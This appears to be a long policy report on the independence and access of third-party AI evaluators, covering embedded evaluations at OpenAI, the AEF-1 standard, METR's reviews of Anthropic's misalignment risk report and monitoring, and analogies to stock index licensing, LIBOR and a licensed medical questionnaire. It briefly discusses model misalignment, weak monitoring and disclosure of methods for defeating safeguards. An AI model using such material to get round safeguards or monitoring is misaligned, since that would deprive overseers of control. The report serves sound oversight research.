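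Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of the work as essential. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

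This rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistaken remark published as a finding. It also makes the most useful kind of tip, that a test is misleading, the hardest to publish, because the employee may know of no document that proves it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce wrote that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz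 welcomed the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners but found that it fell short of Altman's promise.

### AEF-1, clause by clause

The Forum's letter recommends AEF-1, its standard for third-party evaluations, as one example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman sharply criticizes its rules on independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

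Clause 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Read alone, this permits a developer to pay a fee, but it doesn't specify how much money amounts to control. A vendor that earns 5% of its revenue from a developer would presumably pass, while one that earns 60% might not. The Forum's letter adds that embedded evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. A flat fee would satisfy both documents, even if it came from a regular client.

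Bak-Coleman objects that this clause applies only to the developer under evaluation. It would let Anthropic control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. Clause 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding but wouldn't disqualify the evaluator.

Goodfire shows that the situation is plausible. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025 and may still hold the stake, though Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. If so, a tie to Anthropic matters less for the quality of the advice, but OpenAI shouldn't count the result as an independent check.

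American cardiology societies have a stricter rule for such ties. They treat a link to the maker of a competing product as a relevant conflict, and a panel member who has one may discuss the recommendations it affects but not vote on them. An AI evaluator could similarly let a researcher with a conflict run tests but not write the conclusions.

The employment question, in clause 2.4(5), is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". It doesn't cover anyone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. Bak-Coleman contrasts it with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. He gives three examples from AI evaluation. A METR researcher contributed to a report that covered OpenAI soon after leaving the company. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had earlier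 consulted for OpenAI. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, though METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

The last example comes from the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told readers about the job talks even though the checklist didn't cover them. But disclosure leaves readers to guess how much the prospect of a job affected the evaluator's judgment. Removing the evaluator from the project would have avoided this problem, and the American accounting profession's code requires this for auditors who are discussing a job with a client.

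Clause 2.4 of the standard requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This is broad enough to cover a job offer, a recent consulting contract or a sister who works for the developer. Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist has no specific question about these, and people filling in a form tend to disclose only what its questions cover. But the gap is more in the checklist than in the rule, and the Forum could close it by adding a few questions about such ties within a set period.

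No such addition would answer his objection that evaluators depend on the developer for future access. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't settled. Transluce may therefore be writing up its findings while OpenAI decides how much to show it next time. There's no sign that this has influenced Transluce. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate, but an evaluator would struggle to prove that a company had declined to renew its access in retaliation.

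Clause 5.4 of AEF-1 also requires evaluators to adopt and publish a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they discover, according to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, such as a general method for defeating a model's safeguards, so that they can fix them before publication. Such notice delays publication but doesn't give the developer a veto. Transluce treats most behavioural flaws separately and aims to stay free to publish research on them.

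In response to an earlier post by Bak-Coleman, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, but he thought the standard confirmed his criticism. They disagree partly about the standard's purpose. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, and an evaluator can meet them and still have conflicts of interest that readers would want to know about.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He published a diagram of these links with sources, which he made with extensive help from AI, and asked readers to report any errors.

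Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part in it. Both have also given large sums to AI safety work. To judge how much a particular evaluator depends on either donor, one would need to know what share of its budget came from him, what he owned at the time, and whether he could influence the work. An evaluator could publish the budget share every year.

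Bak-Coleman expects his critics to point out that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Doing so removes the donors' personal profit, but a financial interest remains. A charity that owns shares in an AI company has more to give away when the company's value rises, so its grantees may gain slightly from the success of a company they evaluate. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes. This omission seems harder to defend than the narrow question about employment.

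The direction of any bias is less clear here than in Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil companies that fund environmental groups. Many of these donors give because they think advanced AI is dangerous, so their money could encourage alarming findings as easily as reassuring ones. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", might also worry about that. Nobody has compared the findings of evaluators with and without such donors.

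METR's policy has a sensible test for conflicts of interest among its staff, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator could survey a sample of outsiders, giving half of them a report with a full list of donors and the other half the same report without the list, and asking how much they trust the assessment.

### What METR could and couldn't show about Anthropic

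METR published two reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026, and both depended on information from inside the company. The first, published on 20 October, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or training were good. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

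Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring. This is only one case, but it shows that redaction can mislead readers in a particular direction, as well as make them less certain, unless an evaluator who has seen everything is free to warn them.

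The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, followed on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research had probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

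Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable and not only commercial, since faster progress elsewhere could also be dangerous. But the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how well the hidden evidence supports the estimate. Outsiders also can't replicate the estimate without Anthropic's internal records.

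If a second evaluator read the unredacted version and stated whether it supported METR's conclusion, readers would no longer depend on one group's judgment. Anthropic could also release the redacted passages after a year or two, when they would be less useful to rivals. Readers could then see whether the cuts had mostly removed technical secrets or bad news.

Despite the redactions, the published reviews included two unfavourable conclusions that Anthropic hadn't volunteered. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it is little evidence of how a newer firm would fare.

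### Whether companies act on the findings

Publishing a finding doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies responded to such findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports dating from March 2023 to August 2026, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

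Casper and his co-authors narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those (86%). A response counted only if the company had publicly described a particular change, such as a new safeguard or access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

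The definition of a response is strict, so the study doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings. A company that quietly retrained its model after reading a report would count as not having responded. The undercount may be worst for evaluators with inside access, because they often tell the developer about a problem privately, and the developer may fix it before the report appears. But a company could also announce a safeguard that doesn't work and still count among the 25 responses.

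Five days after METR's November review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The review may have prompted the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Rerunning the original tests on the companies' later models could help show whether the companies fixed the flaws. If a flaw was gone, the company might have fixed it without saying so. The lack of public responses would be more worrying if most of the flaws remained. Researchers would need the owner's permission to rerun a secret test.

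### What the law requires

Most of the terms described so far come from contracts. The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a law on independent evaluation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. The experts must be independent of AI providers.

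The Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, commented on a draft rule that describes this access in more detail. The draft included access to a model's weights and the machines that run it, as well as every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. As written, the draft allows much more access than OpenAI gave Transluce.

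These powers apply to evaluations for the Commission, not to private contracts between developers and the evaluators they choose. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give external evaluators appropriate access, but signing it is voluntary. The Commission has also published a non-binding report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

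American rules are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none were. Federal reviews of advanced models are voluntary. Semafor reported that the Trump administration told technology companies it wouldn't publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't compare its terms with the Forum's conditions.

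Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Researchers who work without a developer's permission avoid its publication terms but take a legal risk. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, wrote that independent AI evaluation lacked legal protections and that many researchers didn't report the flaws they found. They offered wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, and proposed a centre that would pass each report to every company affected by the flaw.

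The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. That claim is too strong for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, but it's close to true for unreleased models. If the clearinghouse also assigned the evaluators, it would resemble the arrangement for pollution auditors in Gujarat. It would still need a law or a company's consent to give the evaluators access.

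## What licensing disputes over financial indices and medical questionnaires show

Private companies owned influential measurements long before anyone sold AI evaluations. Stock index owners have litigated for decades over who may use their published figures, and economists and regulators have studied the fees these owners charge. Disputes over a medical questionnaire give more direct evidence of how licence fees affect researchers.

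### What an index licence buys

A stock index turns the prices of a chosen group of shares into one number. Many indices add up the companies' market values (share price times number of shares) and divide the total by a constant called the divisor.

Suppose an index covers two companies worth $600 billion and $400 billion, and the divisor is $10 billion, so the index stands at 100. If the larger company gains 10%, the index rises to 106. If the owner then replaces the smaller company with one worth $200 billion, the total drops from $1,060 billion to $860 billion, although no share has lost value. To keep the index at 106, the owner lowers the divisor to about $8.11 billion.

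Anyone who knows the companies, the share counts and the divisor can calculate the index from public prices. Newspapers print the result every day. Businesses need a licence to build a financial product on the index or to use its name to sell one.

The most familiar product is the exchange-traded fund (ETF), which typically holds the shares in an index so that its value follows the index. *Index Providers* (An, Benetton and Song, 2023) describes the fees for the largest such fund, which tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading American companies. Investors paid the fund's manager, State Street, 0.09% of their money each year. State Street paid the index's owner 0.03% of the fund's assets plus a flat $600,000. The fund had about $400 billion in assets in 2021, so investors paid roughly $360 million, of which the index's owner received just over $120 million.

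Exchanges also need licences to offer futures contracts on an index. The buyer and seller of such a contract agree on a level for the index at a future date, and on that date one pays the other the difference between the agreed level and the actual level. A pension fund that fears a fall in the stock market can sell these contracts so that, if the market falls, its gains on them offset part of its losses on shares.

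Once many contracts refer to an index, traders find it hard to switch to another. The *Wholesale Data Market Study* (2024) by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, explains that each new user of an index makes it easier for the others to find someone to trade with, so the market tends to settle on one standard. A bank that preferred a different index would have few trading partners, and its existing contracts might run for years. Half the users who answered the FCA's survey thought it impossible or unlikely that a rival could displace a standard benchmark.

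Funds depend less on having trading partners. Asset managers told the FCA that they chose well-known indices mainly because their clients wanted familiar names.

An AI developer can switch tests more easily, since it needs nobody's agreement to report a score on a new benchmark, though it can't compare that score with those of older models tested only on the old one. Switching would be harder if contracts or regulations named a particular test, for example by letting a hospital cancel a purchase if a chatbot's AILuminate grade fell.

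### Five American lawsuits

Index owners have mostly relied on misappropriation, a claim that American state law allows against a business that unfairly profits from another's work. The claim dates back to a 1918 case in which the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying the Associated Press's stories and selling them as its own.

In 1979, Commodity Exchange (Comex) asked Standard & Poor's (S&P) for a licence to offer futures on the S&P 500. S&P made an agreement with a rival exchange instead. Comex went ahead with a "Comex 500" contract that would pay out according to S&P's published figure, although no separate Comex index existed. A trial judge ordered Comex not to start trading before a full trial, and the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Standard & Poor's Corporation, Inc. v. Commodity Exchange, Inc.* (1982).

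S&P employed 25 to 30 analysts to keep the index accurate, and the manager who had calculated it for twelve years testified that he couldn't do so the day after leaving the company. S&P also earned royalties from the rival exchange's contract, so Comex would have taken some of its income. But the appeals court didn't decide whether Comex had misappropriated anything, a question two of the three judges considered close. Those two supported the order only because traders would suffer if Comex opened the market and a court later shut it.

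The Chicago Board of Trade had spent more than two years developing a stock index when regulators agreed to allow futures only on well-known, established indices. The exchange then offered Dow Jones 10 cents per transaction to use its name and averages, a deal it expected to be worth $1 million to $2 million a year. Without an agreement, the exchange applied to trade futures on indices identical to Dow Jones's. Its staff had pasted lists of companies cut from Dow Jones's newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, into a draft proposal.

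In October 1983 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three for Dow Jones, according to *When a product is protected*, a news report from the time. Justice Goldenhersh, writing for the majority, accepted that Dow Jones would probably keep producing its averages even if it lost, and that it was somewhat circular to protect licence income that would exist only if the court protected it. But he thought a ruling for Dow Jones might encourage others to create new indices better suited to managing risk, and that this benefit outweighed any harm to the public.

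Justice Simon dissented because he considered competitive injury an essential part of misappropriation and saw none here, since Dow Jones had testified that it had no interest in licensing its averages for futures. The dissent seems stronger on the facts of the case. The exchange had already made its own index, but the regulators' demand for a famous one kept it off the market. A law that required AI developers to pass a "well-established" safety test would give the owners of such tests the same bargaining power. Legislators could limit that power by specifying what a test has to measure and letting several tests qualify.

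By 2005, exchange-traded funds tracked both the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average under licence. A newer exchange, the International Securities Exchange, announced that it would offer options on shares in these funds without a licence of its own. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The index owners sued and lost in the Second Circuit's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. v. International Securities Exchange, Inc.* (2006). The court reasoned that the owners had authorised the sale of the funds' shares to the public, so they could no longer control how the public traded them. The court did not decide whether an exchange could offer a contract that paid out on the index itself.

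In 2007 the same court considered prices set by the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX). A NYMEX committee decided at the end of each day what every oil and gas futures contract was worth, using a formula for heavily traded contracts and some judgment for those that had barely traded. IntercontinentalExchange (ICE), a competitor, copied most of these figures to value its own customers' contracts, and NYMEX sued for copyright infringement.

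NYMEX lost its copyright claim over its prices in the Second Circuit's *New York Mercantile Exchange, Inc. v. IntercontinentalExchange, Inc* (2007). Copyright doesn't protect ideas, and any sensible estimate of a contract's value would fall within a very narrow range, so a copyright in the number would in effect stop competitors from valuing the contract. The judges also saw no need to reward NYMEX for producing the prices, because it couldn't run its exchange without them and regulators required it to record them. NYMEX's chief executive said the defeat "should have no impact on our business", since ICE had been using the prices for years. NYMEX hadn't claimed misappropriation, so the ruling didn't undermine the earlier Illinois decision.

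ISE tested that decision with a plan to offer options on the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones average themselves. It had asked for licences, but the owners had given exclusive ones to the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE). ISE had also created more than two dozen indices, three of which moved closely with the S&P 500, but its attempt to compete with that index had failed. In *Chicago Board Options Exchange, Inc. v. International Securities Exchange, L.L.C.* (2012), the Illinois Appellate Court upheld an order against ISE. The judges agreed that anyone could freely use the published values, but held that ISE could not sell a product that relied on the owners' research and reputation. They also held that copyright law didn't override the owners' claim, because the claim concerned use and not copying.

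The judges had to follow the 1983 decision, but they acknowledged "compelling economic arguments" on ISE's side. CBOE handled more than 90% of American trading in index options, and ISE's expert estimated that the exclusive licences cost investors between $2 billion and $9.7 billion a year. That estimate is weak evidence because the range is wide and the expert was a witness for one side. CBOE's own pricing is better evidence, since it cut its fees for options on ETFs after the 2006 ruling opened that market to competitors.

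The court also observed that tens of thousands of new indices had appeared since 1983, as the Illinois Supreme Court had hoped. Cheaper computing and the growth of index funds could explain most of them. ISE's experience suggests that creating an index is much easier than getting people to trade on it.

### From index levels to leaderboard scores

An AI leaderboard also publishes numbers that other businesses can use. Prediction markets such as Polymarket have taken bets on which company's model will lead Arena's ranking at the end of a month. These bets resemble the Comex 500 contract because they pay out based on a figure that someone else compiles and publishes. Under the Illinois decisions, Arena could plausibly demand a fee from an unlicensed market. Whether it could do so in New York is less certain, since the federal appeals court has avoided the question.

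A researcher who only quotes Arena's scores is much safer legally, because even the judges who ruled for the index owners treated published values as free for anyone to use. A benchmark's owner is therefore even less likely to be able to use the law to stop people from comparing its published results with those of other tests, unless those people had agreed by contract not to.

The lawsuits are less helpful to someone seeking access to a secret test. Comex and ISE already had the index values and went to court over permission to use them. The owner of a hidden answer key can keep outsiders from copying it without a court order.

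### India withdraws a licence

Singapore's exchange began offering futures on India's Nifty 50 index in 2000, under a licence from the National Stock Exchange of India. Foreign investors liked to trade there, partly because they could avoid the paperwork of investing directly in India. In February 2018 the Indian exchanges announced that they would stop licensing their indices and price data to foreign exchanges, to move the trading to India.

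The Singapore exchange announced replacement contracts that would still let investors bet on Indian shares. The Indian exchange's index company went to court in Bombay to stop them, and the dispute moved to arbitration. The Singapore exchange never launched the replacements. The two exchanges agreed to move the business to a financial zone in Gujarat, and trading in the contracts moved there from Singapore in July 2023.

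Singapore's exchange had built a large market on an index whose licence the owner could withdraw, and the owner's reasons for withdrawing it were unrelated to the index's quality. A research group that uses a licensed test to track AI models over several years takes a similar risk. The exchange could still see the Nifty's value every day, and its customers needed time to close their positions, which gave both sides a reason to negotiate. By contrast, if the owner of a secret AI test withdrew a licence, the researchers would keep their old scores but could not compare them with those of new models. They could protect themselves by asking for a fixed notice period, or for the right to keep using the current version after the licence ends.

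### What index users pay

Index licences are private contracts, and most funds don't reveal their terms. An and colleagues searched American funds' regulatory filings from 2010 to 2019 and found licence fees for only about 10% of the ETFs in their sample. Nearly all the licensing revenue came from charges that rise with the size of the fund. They estimate that the share of investors' fund fees that went to index owners grew from 31.4% in 2010 to 35.7% in 2019.

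Five companies owned the indices behind about 95% of the money in the study's sample. The owner's identity explained about a fifth of the variation in how much money funds attracted, but none of the variation in their returns. Investors appear to have paid for a trusted name without getting better performance, although trust may be worth something to people who can't easily judge an index.

An and colleagues then built an economic model of the market to estimate how much of the fee was profit. In 2019 the average licence cost a fund 0.044% of its assets, while providing the index cost about 0.016%. The remaining 0.028%, more than 60% of the fee, was markup. With perfect competition, investors would save about $700 million a year, though someone with $10,000 in a fund would save only $2.80.

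In the model, a new competitor with low fees hardly changed what funds paid. This is consistent with 2016, when the research company Morningstar offered low-cost alternatives to the main indices, with little effect on fees. The estimates rest on the few funds that disclose their fees, and those funds may not be typical. They also rest on costs that the researchers inferred from the model rather than took from company accounts.

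The owners' reported profits also support this. *Can you take me higher?* (Heaton, 2024) reports that index companies had more than $6.5 billion in revenue in 2023 and profit margins of 60–70%. The FCA, which could demand financial data from companies, found that established benchmark owners in Britain had average operating margins of about 56%, compared with 11% for challengers.

About 80% of users who answered the FCA's survey said some benchmarks were essential to their business, and 64% found it hard to compare prices or products. Some contracts required customers who left to delete historical data or pay to keep it. A similar clause in a licence for an AI test would stop a researcher from rechecking old results. Yet 70% of users were satisfied with benchmark quality, and the FCA found no evidence that firms couldn't get the data they needed.

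The FCA decided against controlling prices, partly because it feared that owners would respond by lowering quality or restricting access. It left open the possibility of acting against individual companies under competition law. In the United States, customers have brought an antitrust case over CUSIP codes, the standard identifiers for American securities. They accuse the organisations behind the codes of charging licence fees based on a false copyright claim, and a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Like the S&P 500, CUSIP codes are hard to avoid once everyone else uses them, although they don't measure anything.

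No comparable study exists for AI evaluation. To do one, researchers would need to know vendors' private prices and what their tests cost to run. The index market suggests that a cheaper test won't necessarily bring prices down if customers want a score from a famous leaderboard.

But index owners collect fees from the users of an index, whereas AI evaluators collect them from the developers they evaluate. S&P charges the funds and exchanges that use its index, and the 500 companies don't pay to be in it. High index fees are therefore mainly a problem of cost, while fees from AI developers also create a conflict of interest.

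### Benchmark rules after LIBOR

The most serious benchmark scandal in finance involved LIBOR, an interest rate that lenders used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of banks estimated what they would pay to borrow from one another, and the administrator averaged the estimates after discarding the highest and lowest. The banks often had few real loans to base their estimates on. In 2012 regulators revealed that staff at Barclays had submitted false estimates, sometimes to help the bank's traders and sometimes to make the bank look healthier during the financial crisis. Other banks later admitted similar conduct.

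In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, responded with 19 principles for benchmarks. They make a benchmark's administrator responsible for every stage of producing it, even if other companies do part of the work. These requirements would also suit AI tests:

- The administrator has to identify conflicts of interest, manage them and disclose the important ones.
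- It has to publish its method in enough detail for users to judge whether the benchmark is suitable.
- With each result, it has to explain briefly how far it relied on market data and how far on expert judgment.
- It has to give notice of important changes to the method, explain them and let users comment first.
- It needs a plan for what users should do if the benchmark ends.
- It has to keep records for five years, handle complaints and appoint an independent auditor to check that it follows its own rules.

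The owner of an AI test could do all this without publishing any questions. For example, it could disclose that it had replaced 25 questions since the last release and that an AI model graded 40% of the answers. The auditor would see the questions under a confidentiality agreement. A plan for retiring the benchmark would have helped users of SWE-bench Verified, whom OpenAI sent to a replacement that it later rejected too.

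LIBOR also resembles letting developers report their own scores, because in both cases the people who supply the figures gain from the result. A bank's estimate was hard to disprove because it described a loan that might never have taken place. Outsiders can rerun a developer's test if they have access to both the test and the model, but a secret test on an unreleased model is about as hard to check as a LIBOR estimate was.

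The principles aren't binding, although the European Union and Britain later put many of the same requirements into law. An auditor can confirm that an administrator followed its method without showing that the method measures the right thing. The principles also don't limit licence fees. British law requires the owners of "critical" benchmarks to license them on fair and non-discriminatory terms, but a benchmark can't count as critical if it draws only on prices from regulated exchanges. A stock index based only on those prices is therefore exempt, however many funds depend on it.

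A bad benchmark is also hard to replace, even under good rules. Regulators needed years to move the market away from LIBOR, and its main dollar version lasted until June 2023, eleven years after the Barclays case.

### The Morisky scale and its licence fees

The Morisky Medication Adherence Scale is a questionnaire researchers use to find out whether patients take their medicine as prescribed. Donald Morisky, a public health researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, expanded it from four questions to eight in a 2008 paper and then made a business of licensing it.

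Retraction Watch (2017), a news site that tracks withdrawn scientific papers, reported that some uses of Morisky's scale were free but others could cost up to $100,000. Morisky's business partner, Steve Trubow, said he had contacted hundreds of people in a year who had used the scale without permission. They could apply for a retroactive licence, possibly for a fee, or retract their papers.

Some papers were retracted. A group in Arkansas withdrew a study of pain medication in palliative care but disputed the demand, arguing that federal money had paid for the scale's development, according to Retraction Watch's *Should publicly funded research tools be free for researchers to use?* (2018). A paper on heart failure patients by researchers in Karachi was retracted for unlicensed use of the scale, according to the notice by Rehman, Siddiqui and Karim (2019) in *Retraction*. Retraction Watch's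 *Journal pulls paper from Ethiopia for unlicensed use of questionnaire* (2023) reports that a publisher noticed a missing licence itself and retracted an Ethiopian team's study, which had found that people with diabetes were more likely to take their medicine if they had a glucose meter at home.

None of these notices cited an error in the research. Because of a dispute about payment, readers lost results that may well have been correct. A licence didn't always prevent disputes. Adrienne Casebeer and her colleagues had a licence, but Morisky still asked for changes to one of their papers after it appeared. In response, they asked another journal to remove the scale from a second paper, and that journal retracted the paper.

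Retraction Watch's *Papers continue to face retractions for failure to license pricy tool* reports at least nine retractions over licensing, including two in 2025. An earlier article on the site linked the scale to nearly 20 retractions, a figure that may include papers whose notices gave no clear reason. Both numbers are small compared with the hundreds of researchers Trubow contacted, most of whom must have paid, received a free licence, changed their papers or ignored him. Retraction counts also exclude researchers who avoided the scale because of its price, and nobody has counted those researchers.

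The fees prompted some people to look for substitutes. After legal threats forced corrections to papers in its journals, one open-access publisher discouraged authors from using questionnaires without an open licence and offered to waive its submission fee for papers that developed free alternatives (Retraction Watch, *Legal threats once again force corrections over a scale measuring medication usage*, 2019). LiWanPo and Peterson labelled their 2021 pharmacy journal article, *Drug compliance and the Morisky Adherence Scale*, "an expression of concern and a warning".

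### An error in the paper behind the scale

Researchers paid for the scale partly because the 2008 paper seemed to show that it worked. The paper reported that a low score identified 93% of patients with uncontrolled blood pressure (sensitivity) and that a higher score identified 53% of those with controlled blood pressure (specificity).

In 2019 Michael Ortiz, of the University of New South Wales, noticed that these figures didn't match the paper's own data. He rebuilt the underlying table from the percentages it gave for its 1,367 patients:

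| Score on the scale | Blood pressure uncontrolled | Blood pressure controlled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 295 | 144 | 439 |
| Medium or high | 486 | 442 | 928 |
| Total | 781 | 586 | 1,367 |

By this table, the sensitivity was 295 out of 781, or 38%, and the specificity was 442 out of 586, or 75%. The scale classified 54% of the patients correctly, while guessing that every patient had uncontrolled blood pressure would have been right 57% of the time.

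The scale was slightly more accurate than a coin toss, although Ortiz wrote that it might not be. Among patients with low scores, 67% had uncontrolled blood pressure, compared with 52% of the others, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The scale was still far too inaccurate to diagnose individual patients.

Morisky replied that Ortiz had thrown away information by reducing a 0-to-8 score to two categories. But sensitivity and specificity require a cut-off, and according to Ortiz the paper had used the same one. The journal published Ortiz's criticism in April 2021, about two years after he raised it. It retracted the paper in 2023, after an independent statistical review found the results misleading. Retraction Watch's *Paper that helped form basis of pricy research tool retracted* (2023) reports that other papers had cited it 1,889 times by then, including 259 times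 since October 2021.

The evidence doesn't show that licence fees caused this delay. Anyone could read the eight questions and the published percentages, and Ortiz needed no licence to do the arithmetic. Nobody seems to have done it publicly for eleven years, and then the journal was slow. Morisky did, however, have a financial interest in the scale's reputation, and Ortiz says the paper didn't disclose it. Reviewers might have checked the numbers more carefully if they had known that an author could profit from the result.

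A secret AI test would be harder to correct. Ortiz could find the error because the paper gave enough detail to reconstruct how many patients fell into each group. If a test's owner publishes only an average score, outsiders can't do a similar check.

However, the owner of a secret test can ask for payment before sharing it, so researchers are less likely to use it without realising they need a licence. The greater danger is a contract that lets the owner object to a paper after the researchers have done the work. *Papers retracted for using a copyrighted questionnaire* (Phillips, 2025) describes a similar problem with software, in which scientists had papers retracted because they had used an unlicensed commercial program for a calculation.

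The Morisky cases show that fees can lead to published research being removed, but not how much research fees prevent. Someone could measure that by counting the studies that used certain questionnaires or AI tests before and after their owners started charging, and comparing the change with that for similar tools that stayed free. If use of the newly priced tools fell by much more, and mainly among researchers with small budgets, fees would be the likely cause.

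### How long a standard lasts

S&P has published its 500-company index since 1957 and Dow Jones its industrial average since 1896, but OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified about a year and a half after releasing it. An index can last because its owner replaces companies as the economy changes and because share prices can rise without limit. A fixed set of questions is of little use for comparing the best models once they can all answer nearly every question.

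The owner of a fixed AI test therefore has less time to exploit its position than the owner of an index. It also has less time to recover the cost of writing the questions, which could push prices up while the test is still useful. Courts are too slow to help much in either case. ISE announced its options on the S&P 500 in November 2006 and lost its appeal in May 2012, and most AI benchmarks stop being useful in less time than that.

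Arena is more like an index than most AI tests are. Visitors keep submitting new prompts, so the ranking can continue as models improve. Arena's value lies in its name and its large number of voters. A competitor could copy its published code and still have trouble attracting enough people to vote. If Arena raised its prices and developers kept buying as many evaluations despite cheaper alternatives, it would have the kind of market power that An and colleagues found among index owners.

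## Trials of ways to keep tests secret and results checkable

A benchmark's owner can hide the questions and still give outsiders some way to check the scores. Researchers have proposed publishing everything except the questions, running tests inside protected hardware, releasing the questions once a test is over, and giving independent reviewers some control. Most of these ideas have had only a small trial or none.

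### Publishing the design

Truong and colleagues want owners to publish a benchmark's design and hide its content. They studied five tests and treat the SAT as a precedent for AI benchmarks. They rated the other four:

| Test | Secrecy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition tests | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| Scale AI's SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
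| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| Stanford's HELM | Low | High | High |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments. The researchers trust NIST partly because it has no commercial stake and publishes error analyses, including how errors differ between demographic groups. HELM documents 42 scenarios and seven metrics, but a developer can train on nearly all the questions. Scale AI describes SEAL's broad task categories, but outsiders can't study individual mistakes.

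The proposal is unclear about whether scoring methods should be public. Truong and colleagues count the formula that combines the grades as content, and they criticise Arena's public formula because developers can optimise for it. But elsewhere they want owners to publish their scoring criteria. Publishing seems better in Arena's case, because knowing the formula does little to help a developer win votes, and nobody could recompute the ranking without it.

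Publishing a test's design would rarely expose a wrong answer in its hidden key. In 1982 about 300,000 students took a version of the SAT with a geometry question that had no right answer among its choices. Because they could see the question, three of them noticed the mistake and told the test's makers, who rescored the exam. Epoch AI had described what FrontierMath was meant to measure, but nobody could have learned from that description that 42% of the problems would need correcting or removing.

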